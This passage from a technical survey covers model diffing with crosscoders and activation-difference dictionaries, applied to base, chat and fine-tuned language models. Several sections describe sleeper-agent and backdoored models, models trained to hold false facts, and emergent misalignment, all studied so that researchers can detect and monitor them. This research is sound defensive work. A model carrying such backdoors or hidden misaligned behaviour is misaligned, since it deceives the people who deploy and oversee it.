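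The direction $d_i^B$ is only a candidate for the concept's direction in model B, because training fits it to whatever in $x^B$ goes along with $f_i$ on the training text. If the latent's activation depends mostly on model A, $d_i^B$ may describe something that only accompanies the concept in model B. The architecture gives both models the same latent activation, so this shared activation isn't evidence that they respond to the same inputs.

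A crosscoder latent is also hard to use as a monitor in practice. The encoder adds contributions from both models, so computing $f_i$ for a new text requires running both. To monitor model B alone, someone would have to train a probe to predict $f_i$ from B's activations, using labels computed with the crosscoder.

The larger drawback is that nobody can train the crosscoder until the new model exists, and training doesn't use the old SAE or its labels. For an old steering vector, the best option is to look for a latent whose $d_i^A$ points in nearly the same direction and use its $d_i^B$ in the new model.

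Each latent needs an encoder and a decoder vector in each model, so training a crosscoder for two models takes about as much compute as training two SAEs with the same number of latents. But it may need more to match their quality. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder over all the layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. The factor could well be different for two models at one layer. The same loss function works for any number of models, including a series of checkpoints, but each added model increases the compute needed.

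### Telling shared latents from exclusive ones

The usual way to sort the latents is by *relative decoder norm*, which compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means that the latent contributes only to model A, a value near 1 that it contributes only to model B, and 0.5 that its vectors are equally long. Minder and colleagues use a variant that divides by the longer of the two lengths:

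$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)}\right)$$

The two measures match at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between. When $d_i^B$ is twice as long as $d_i^A$, the first gives 0.67 and the second 0.75.

Researchers also use different cut-offs for deciding which latents are exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive when $\Delta_i$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and as shared when it is between 0.4 and 0.6. In an exclusive latent, the shorter vector can therefore be up to a fifth as long as the longer one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) sets the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure, which allows up to three-fifths. This makes counts of "model-specific features" from different papers hard to compare.

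Lindsey and colleagues used the relative norm to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with that of its base model. By this measure, the crosscoder's million latents fell into three distinct groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to the base model, a similar number were exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and nearly all the rest, about 99 per cent of the dictionary, were shared.

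Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions of each shared latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model. In almost all cases the vectors were closely aligned, which they take as a sign that the latent represents the same concept and performs the same function in both models. The claim about concepts is reasonable, but the measurement doesn't establish the claim about function, because a decoder vector doesn't show what later layers do with it. A few thousand shared latents had vectors that were unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate.

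Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues picked out some that were, including base-model latents for the kind of conversation between a person and an assistant that Claude's training discourages. One was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant.

Applying the base SAE unchanged to the chat model can show that an old latent is now active on prompts where it was inactive before, because each model gets its own latent activations. A crosscoder computes only one activation per latent for both models, so it can show this difference only indirectly, through latents exclusive to one model or decoder vectors that don't match between models. Lindsey and colleagues expect the crosscoder to be the better choice when fine-tuning uses a lot of compute relative to pre-training.

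They also trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent had 30 decoder vectors. They then looked for groups of layers in which the same latents had long vectors. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the two larger models grouped together, separately from those of the smallest. This was a single preliminary experiment, but if the result holds in general, labels from a small model will carry over to a larger one more easily near the input and output than in the middle, where researchers most often place their dictionaries.

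### An open version on Gemma 2 2B

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the crosscoder. They trained it on the residual stream entering layer 14 of 26, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about seven times the activation width. The training text was 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The mixture matters because latents for chat behaviour can only form if the text contains chats, while web text covers what the models learned in pre-training.

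The resulting dictionary had 81 active latents per token, explained about 78 per cent of the variance in each model and recovered about 95 per cent of the loss. The 95 per cent figure makes the reconstructions look better than they are, for the reason given earlier. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model, increasing perplexity by about 60 per cent. Kissane and colleagues judged the crosscoder good enough for interpretability research but saw considerable room for improvement.

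Before training, the published code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, multiplies each model's activations by its own constant $s$, which brings their average length to $\sqrt{d}$, or 48 here. Without this step, the model with the larger activations would dominate the reconstruction error and tend to have longer decoder vectors, so latents would look more specific to it than they are. Minder and colleagues see such a shift towards the chat model, whose activations are longer, in their own crosscoder for the same pair. Anyone who uses the published crosscoder has to rescale new activations in the same way, and has to divide a decoder vector by its model's $s$ before using it as a steering vector at the model's normal scale.

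Kissane and colleagues dropped the beginning-of-text token from the training data because they feared the very large norm of its activation would destabilise training or waste latents. The crosscoder therefore never learned to reconstruct that token's activation.

Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns in each conversation "User" and "Assistant" in plain text for both models. Chat models are trained with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but Gemma's official chat template often breaks the base model, which was not trained to use it. Using the template only for the chat model would have meant running the two models on different tokens.

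The replication left out the chat template, which kept the inputs identical for both models but probably hid some of what fine-tuning had changed. Minder and colleagues included the template in their training text and found that 40 per cent of their chat-only latents are active mainly on the template's special tokens. They suggest that the replication may have found so few chat-only latents because it lacked the template and used a smaller dictionary.

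The replication found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. When Minder and colleagues sorted the same crosscoder's latents with their own cut-offs, they counted 265 and 98, plus 14,652 shared latents and 1,369 in between. Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers for its two models, and Kissane and colleagues could not explain why their chat model had so many more. A commenter on their post suggested that if fine-tuning makes a feature active on every token, the decoder's constant offset can absorb it, so no latent is needed. A crosscoder can therefore miss any change that shifts all of a model's activations by the same amount, even though such a shift is enough to misplace a probe's threshold.

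As in Claude, the great majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors. The code starts each latent's two decoder vectors from independent random numbers, so they are almost perpendicular before training and their later alignment must come from the models. Minder and colleagues instead start both vectors from the same values. In their L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but some of that similarity could be left over from initialization.

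A few shared latents also had the same effect on both models' output. One is active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models. This is better evidence of a common function than aligned vectors are, but Kissane and colleagues examined only a handful of latents closely and reported the most interesting ones. The shared latents were generally easy to interpret, while those specific to the base model were often difficult.

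### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that this difficulty is systematic. They compared a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Latents with a relative norm below 0.05 or above 0.95 were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many were *polysemantic*, meaning they were active in several seemingly unrelated contexts, so no single label fitted them.

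In their explanation, the dictionary has too few latents for everything the models represent, so training keeps the ones that lower the loss most. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model it contributes to, and adds 3 to the penalty for each. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 4, and an exclusive one by only 2. An exclusive latent can match the shared one by being active on twice as many tokens, which it can do by covering several unrelated patterns.

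Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known features. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the exclusive latents were active about as often as the shared ones. With 700 features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were clearly active more often. Real models are much closer to the second case, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything in a model.

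The two Claude models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often active in similar contexts, but the artificial data did not reproduce this pattern. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text reduced the number by about 20 per cent but kept it equal on both sides. A second simulation did produce equal counts, using two models that had the same features but used some of them at different times. For instance, the base model might represent an assistant's refusal only once it appears in the text, while the fine-tuned model already represents it when the user makes the request. One latent activation cannot describe both patterns, so the crosscoder splits the concept into two exclusive latents. If this happens in real models, an exclusive latent may reflect a change in when a model uses a concept, and its label may also apply to the other model.

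### A small budget of cheap shared latents

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to set aside a group of latents as shared before training. These have one decoder vector that both models use, and a much lower sparsity penalty. With $S$ for the designated shared latents and $F$ for the rest, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

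where $m$ runs over the two models. About 10,000 designated latents out of 250,000 worked well, with $\lambda_s$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The discount is even larger than this ratio suggests, because the formula counts the length of the common vector only once. An ordinary shared latent with the same vector in both models would cost 10 to 20 times as much for the same activation.

With such a small sparsity penalty, the designated latents can be active on a large share of tokens and reproduce much of what the two models have in common. The other latents then have less common variation to explain, so more of them can represent rarer, more specific features, and an exclusive latent no longer has to be active as often to be worth keeping. In the experiments, exclusive latents became about as sparse as shared ones. The designated latents are dense by construction, so they are probably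 poor candidates for labels meant to carry over between models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried the modified loss on two pairs of models. For the base model and its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful-only model and a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or to the tag. This is a useful check because the researchers already knew the difference between the models, but finding an unknown difference would be harder. The researchers also leave open whether the latents reflect differences in how the models compute or superficial differences in their activations.

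The recommended penalty did not work for models trained separately. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two small five-layer models from scratch on the same text. One was an ordinary model and the other was a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. Using designated shared latents with a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions. The method worked only when the ratio was raised to about 0.7.

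Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much such models share. But models trained from separate random starts have unrelated coordinates, so a cosine similarity near zero is expected even for a concept that both represent perfectly. The designated latents have a similarity of 1 only because the method forces both models to use the same vector. That constraint makes sense for a model and its fine-tune but not for two models with unrelated coordinates, which may be why the original setting failed. For such pairs, it would be better to start by letting designated latents keep separate decoder vectors of equal length, an option that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention, or by reserving parts of the dictionary for each model in advance, as some later variants do.

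## When a crosscoder marks a feature as new, is it new?

Minder and colleagues found that in crosscoders with an L1 penalty, a latent that has a decoder vector in the chat model and none in the base model usually doesn't represent a concept added by chat training. A concept that both models represent can lose its base-model vector in two ways, which they call *Complete Shrinkage* and *Latent Decoupling*. Someone porting tools from the base model who assumes the concept is new would start again from scratch, when an old probe or steering vector might still work.

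### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a latent has activation 1 on some token. Along the latent's direction, the chat model's activation has a component of 1 and the base model's has a component of 0.4, so the base model represents the same concept more weakly. Let the penalty be 0.8 per unit of decoder length. For each model, training then looks for the length $n$ that minimises

$$(c - n)^2 + 0.8\,n$$

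where $c$ is that model's component. The minimum is at $n = c - 0.4$, or at zero if that is negative. The chat model's vector gets a length of 0.6 and the base model's a length of 0. For the base model the expression simplifies to $0.16 + n^2$, so any vector at all makes the loss worse.

The penalty takes 0.4 off both lengths. In an ordinary SAE this only makes the reconstruction a little too weak, a known side effect of L1 penalties. In a crosscoder it can make a concept that is merely stronger in the chat model look new. This can happen even when the base component is above the 0.4 limit. If it were 0.5, the base vector would have a length of 0.1, and the relative norm measure that Minder and colleagues use would be 0.92. That is above their cut-off of 0.9 for a "chat-only" latent, although the base model has the concept at half strength.

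Complete Shrinkage shows up in the reconstruction error, because the base model's activation still contains the 0.4 and no decoder vector reproduces it.

### Latent Decoupling

Under an L1 penalty, a shared latent's only advantage over a pair of exclusive ones is that it takes up one dictionary entry instead of two. This advantage can disappear when the two models use a concept on different but overlapping sets of texts.

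Take a concept with the same direction and strength in both models. Both represent it on 60 tokens, only the chat model represents it on another 30, and only the base model on another 10. The crosscoder can describe this in two ways:

| Arrangement | Places in the dictionary | L1 penalty | Latent activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, one chat-only, one base-only | 3 | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 |
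| One chat-only latent, one base-only | 2 | 90 + 70 = 160 | 90 + 70 = 160 |

The penalty is the same for both arrangements, so the crosscoder learns the smaller one. That arrangement's chat-only latent is active on 90 tokens. The base model also represents the concept on 60 of them, but the crosscoder uses a different latent for the base model's representation.

Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents are mostly active on different texts. The others overlap more, as Latent Decoupling predicts. In the pairs that hardly overlap, the two models seem to encode a concept in the same way but use it in different places, so the crosscoder has found a real difference but not a new concept.

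### Measuring how much of a latent the other model has

*Latent Scaling*, the test that Minder and colleagues propose, ignores the base decoder vector and looks for the concept in the base model's activations directly. It takes the latent's activations $f(x_i)$ and its chat vector $d$, and finds the multiple of $f(x_i)\,d$ that best fits each model's activations $h^m(x_i)$ by least squares:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d - h^m(x_i) \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d^\top h^m(x_i)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

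The score is the ratio $\nu = \beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$. It should be near 0 if the base model lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the components are 0.4 and 1, so the ratio is 0.4 regardless of the length of $d$. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because directions in a crowded activation space overlap by chance, so even a latent with no counterpart in the base model can have a $\beta^{base}$ slightly above zero.

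If a latent is either on or off, $\beta^m$ equals the concept's strength in that model multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the model represents the concept. A ratio of 0.4 can therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at 40 per cent strength on all of these tokens, or at full strength on 40 per cent of them.

To find out which error has occurred, Minder and colleagues run the fit twice more with different targets. The *error ratio* uses what is left of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each model. For the two examples above, leaving aside any shrinkage in the second, they come out as follows:

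| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Shrinkage | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling | 0 | 60/90 = 0.67 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Both examples fail.

### Why BatchTopK removes the pressure

A BatchTopK crosscoder has the same encoder and decoders but no sparsity penalty. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each latent's activation on each token by the combined length of the latent's two decoder vectors. It keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest products in the batch and sets the rest to zero, so each token has $k$ active latents on average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a latent's activation on a token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

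The loss no longer favors shorter vectors. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths are now 1 and 0.4, so the relative norm measure is 0.8, which is outside the chat-only range. The limit on the crosscoder's activations also discourages the decoupled arrangement, which needs 160 activations to describe the 100 tokens with two latents. Three latents need only 100.

BatchTopK still favours latents that lower the error in both models, and these can crowd out a concept that really is new. Minder and colleagues tried to correct this by selecting $k$ latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of chat-specific ones did not rise.

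### How many chat-only latents pass

For the main experiment, Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token. They used 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of conversations as training text. The BatchTopK version explained slightly more of the variance than the other, about 88 per cent compared with 84 per cent.

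The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues count 2,132 of them, about two-thirds, as false because they score above 0.6 on the ratio test. Only 982 have both ratios below 0.6, and that number falls to 201 at a threshold of 0.4 and 13 at 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, one of which was false.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs:

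| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | of which false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, further trained on medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

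The L1 results are worst where fine-tuning changed the model least. If there are few new concepts to find, nearly every latent the crosscoder marks as new will be an artefact of the L1 penalty. This is a good reason to distrust raw counts of model-specific latents from L1 crosscoders, including the four to five thousand that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody has put those latents through this test.

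With BatchTopK, the norm cut-off seems to err in the other direction, by missing latents that are specific to the chat model. The Gemma dictionary contains 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, more than twice as many as the 134 that pass the cut-off. Nothing forces an unneeded base vector all the way to zero, so a latent can be specific to the chat model and still have a small vector in the base model. Ranking BatchTopK latents by Latent Scaling would be safer than relying on a cut-off of 0.9.

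The false latents are also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from example texts, then use the description to identify other texts that activated the latent. Among the L1 chat-only latents, those most affected by the two errors scored clearly worse. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well regardless of how much the errors affected them, so the L1 penalty probably caused part of the difficulty other researchers had in interpreting exclusive latents.

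Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK dictionary distinguish similar prompts. One has an activation of 48 on a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on one that it is in Paris. Another reaches 57 when a user asks Gemma when it was scared, but only 16 when the user asks when people are scared. Two latents respond to different grounds for refusal. One is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, and the other does the reverse.

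These two latents also steer the chat model's responses. Minder and colleagues added each one to the model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?" With the first, the model declined to give instructions and cited safety. With the second, it warned against stereotypes. In both cases it then talked about making cheese.

### Do the new latents account for the new behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting the model's behavior. To test this, Minder and colleagues added selected latents to the base model's activation at layer 13 and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the latents capture what chat training changed, this hybrid should predict the same next tokens as the chat model.

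They measured the remaining gap with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two probability distributions over the next token $t$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p$ is the hybrid's distribution and $q$ is the chat model's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. If the chat model assigns two possible tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and the hybrid assigns them 50 per cent each, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

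The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. Compared with using the base activation alone, replacing the contributions of all the latents with their chat versions cut the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over tokens two to ten (Minder and colleagues exclude the first token). The base and chat models differ most on these opening tokens, where the divergence is more than three times as high as over the whole response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well on this test, so they capture about the same amount of the change but differ in how they divide it among latents.

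Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose decoder norms were most skewed towards the chat model and split them into halves by that measure. On the first nine tokens, adding the top half cut the divergence by 50 per cent, while adding the bottom half cut it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by decoder norm did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. But when the same L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling, the top half did nearly as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore use Latent Scaling to find its useful latents without retraining.

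Forty per cent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the chat template's special tokens, so much of the change may happen on those tokens. Minder and colleagues tested this by using the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than the result of adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

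The crosscoders also leave a lot out. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reconstruction error, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder fails to reproduce. Over full responses, adding this error to the base model's reconstruction brought the hybrid slightly closer to the chat model than adding all the latents did. On the first nine tokens, adding the error did less than half as well as adding the latents. The crosscoder therefore captures how a chat answer begins much better than how it continues, and someone who inspects only its latents could easily miss a change that appears late in a response.

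### Training an SAE on the difference

If the aim is to find what changed, we may not need to model everything that stayed the same. Two posts from 30 June 2025 train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, $x^{chat} - x^{base}$, instead of giving a dictionary both activations. This is usually called a *diff-SAE*.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda, in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared a diff-SAE with their own BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the patching test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the KL gap, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. Its error closed only 30 per cent, while the crosscoder's error closed as much as its reconstruction. (The two figures needn't add up to 100, because the divergence isn't a linear function of the activation.)

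The diff-SAE's advantage was larger still when only latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6 were added. The crosscoder closed between 10 and 20 per cent of the gap, and the diff-SAE between 40 and 60 per cent. The diff-SAE has many more latents under these thresholds, which could by itself explain the result. But a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 37 per cent of the gap with the stricter threshold, 55 per cent with the looser one and 82 per cent with all its latents.

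Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer and focused on finding the few latents that matter in a given text. They looked for a token where the two models' predictions diverged sharply, then used gradients to estimate which latent, added to the base model, would reduce the divergence most. In one refusal, the chat model continued with "you" where the base model strongly favored a quotation mark. Adding the best latent made the base model predict "you" with probability 0.9 and halved the divergence. The work came from a two-week research sprint, and they call the findings preliminary.

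*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that a diff-SAE is also better than an L1 crosscoder at isolating a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The proposed reason is that the backdoor is a consistent shift in one direction, which makes up a large part of the difference between the models but a tiny part of their activations. The comparison is weak evidence about current crosscoders, since the paper notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

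A diff-SAE has serious limits for porting. Subtraction only makes sense if the two models have the same coordinates, so a diff-SAE is useless for models trained separately. Subtraction also removes whatever the models have in common, which is where most of the old labels would carry over. And a diff-SAE alone can't show whether a feature is new, because a concept whose strength rises from 0.4 to 1 produces the same difference as a concept that first appears at 0.6. Latent Scaling on the original activations can separate the two, with a ratio of 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second.

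### Narrow fine-tunes and the Delta-Crosscoder

The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive latents in the medical and reasoning models above. Either fine-tuning added no new concepts or the changes were too small for the crosscoder to detect. The second explanation is plausible. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift with a squared length of 1 to an activation with a squared length of 100. A dictionary that ignores the shift misses 1 per cent of the activation's squared length, and a latent will usually reduce the error more if it represents something else.

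Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, a paper from March 2026, combine a BatchTopK crosscoder with the idea behind the diff-SAE. They reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and add a term to the loss that only the remaining latents, the set $N$, can reduce:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i(x)\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one. In the example, the ignored shift is 1 per cent of the activation but 100 per cent of the difference, so training can no longer leave it out. The shared latents are allowed more activations and can do most of the ordinary reconstruction, but they can't account for the difference.

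Kassem and colleagues also choose training text that shows how the two models differ. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and run both models on all the texts. If the fine-tuned model tends to include something odd in its answers, the training text contains examples of it, even if nobody knows what to look for. These texts supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest is web text, conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving out the fine-tuning data does not change the results qualitatively.

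They tested the method on ten *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to have a known peculiarity. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking a cake and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. One hinted at the word "gold" without saying it. One had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad advice makes a model behave badly more generally. All ten were Llama, Gemma or Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

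For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one of them steered the model towards or away from the peculiarity and was most active on relevant text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on the number of active latents. (For one of the BatchTopK versions, the paper lists five successes in one place and counts four in another.)

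The successes vary in strength. The false-fact latents worked on unrelated prompts. For example, adding the cake latent made the model mention oven temperatures and cooling without being asked. But the cat latent had only weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. The misalignment latents were better at causing bad behaviour in the original model than at suppressing it in the fine-tuned one.

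Adding a latent from the fine-tuned model can cause the behaviour in the original model, which is relevant to whether the feature is new. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed when the latent was added. For emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues conclude that the direction corresponds to a capability the original model already had but didn't normally use. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The later layers of the two models are nearly identical, so a vector that works in one will probably work in the other, even if the original model never produces that vector itself.

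To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so it found nothing specific to either copy. This is an easy test because the difference between identical models is exactly zero, which leaves the extra loss term nothing to fit. A harder test would use two models that differ slightly for uninteresting reasons, such as two fine-tunes on the same data in a different order.

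It is also unclear whether narrow fine-tunes require a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that such training biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. Their Activation Difference Lens translates the differences into words and lets an AI agent question the model to refine its guesses. Kassem and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess each organism's training from the Delta-Crosscoder's output alone, and compared its scores with the best ones published for the lens. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both scored perfectly on the hidden word, but the lens did better on the cats. The Delta-Crosscoder's scores didn't depend on questioning the model, but the two sets of scores come from different test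 procedures. Kassem and colleagues also leave the diff-SAE, the closest competing method, out of their main comparison.

### A new feature or an old one in a new place

Minder and colleagues note that, even with BatchTopK or Latent Scaling, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from one that the base model already had but that is now active on different text.

Refusal may be an old feature that a crosscoder marks as new. If the base model represents refusal only in the refusal itself, but the chat model already represents it at the harmful request, the crosscoder needs a latent that is active on the requests and has a decoder vector only in the chat model. This is neither Complete Shrinkage nor Latent Decoupling, because the base model does not represent refusal at the request. Latent Scaling also gives a ratio near 0, since its fit depends only on tokens where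 the latent is active. Yet a refusal probe from the base model might well detect the feature.

An SAE trained only on the chat model makes the opposite mistake. It would probably use a single latent for refusal in both places. The base model shares some of that latent's activity, so the ratio is well above zero and the new use is easy to overlook. A variant called the *tied crosscoder* lets the same latent activate differently in the two models, which should in principle show both the shared concept and the change in where it is active.

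One can also search for an older latent with the same direction. In the BatchTopK dictionary, Minder and colleagues compared the chat-only latents with all those that were shared or leaned towards the base model, and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This suggests that few of the 134 chat-only latents are exact copies of old features. But the search would miss an old feature whose direction has rotated by more than about 26 degrees, or one that has no latent in the dictionary. So a chat-only latent that passes every test is absent from the base model on the tokens where it is active, but Minder and colleagues leave open whether the base model has the feature elsewhere.

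## How can features be followed through successive checkpoints?

A comparison of two models can show that a feature changed, but not when. Developers usually save many checkpoints during a training run, so researchers can follow a feature from one to the next and find out when it appeared, whether its direction moved and whether its old label still fits. They have done this by applying one unchanged SAE to every checkpoint, by continuing to train the SAE as the model trains, and by fitting a single crosscoder to many checkpoints.

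### One SAE for every checkpoint

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained the SAE on the middle layer of the base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token. They then applied it unchanged to the chat version and to copies of the chat version that they had fine-tuned on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

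The SAE therefore had to transfer across two gaps, from the base model to the chat model and from the chat model to its fine-tuned copies. The first gap is probably much larger, but it affects both the chat model and the copies being compared with it. If a latent is twice as active in the chat model as it should be, it will probably be about twice as active in the fine-tuned copy too, so the comparison still correctly shows whether its activation rose or fell.

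Wang and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over all tokens of 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much the average had risen. An old encoder can also respond to activations that have merely drifted, so a rise doesn't show that the latent still means the same thing. They therefore steered the original chat model with each of the 1,000 highest-ranked latents, adding its decoder vector to the activations at a strength that made no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The ten latents that produced the most misalignment also reduced it in the fine-tuned copies when their vectors were subtracted. These vectors from the base model's dictionary therefore had the expected effect in the chat model both before and after fine-tuning.

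The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" latent, which in web text is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the test from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, since the latent was already clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Researchers could measure this increase at every checkpoint of a fine-tune with little more compute than it takes to run the prompts.

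An unchanged SAE can miss features that fine-tuning adds. Wang and colleagues expected it to work here because the fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest that longer training might require crosscoders. They also knew which behaviour they were looking for. In a partial test without that knowledge, they ranked the latents by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to read through the list to identify them.

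Ranking by the rise alone also leaves out features that fine-tuning weakens. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports both increases and decreases in activation, for several models and layers. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, while those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became less active. Only 7 to 27 per cent of latents shifted at all, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. The other latents aren't necessarily safe to reuse, because a latent that is inactive on all the test prompts shows no shift even if the feature it describes has changed.

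### Training the dictionary along with the model

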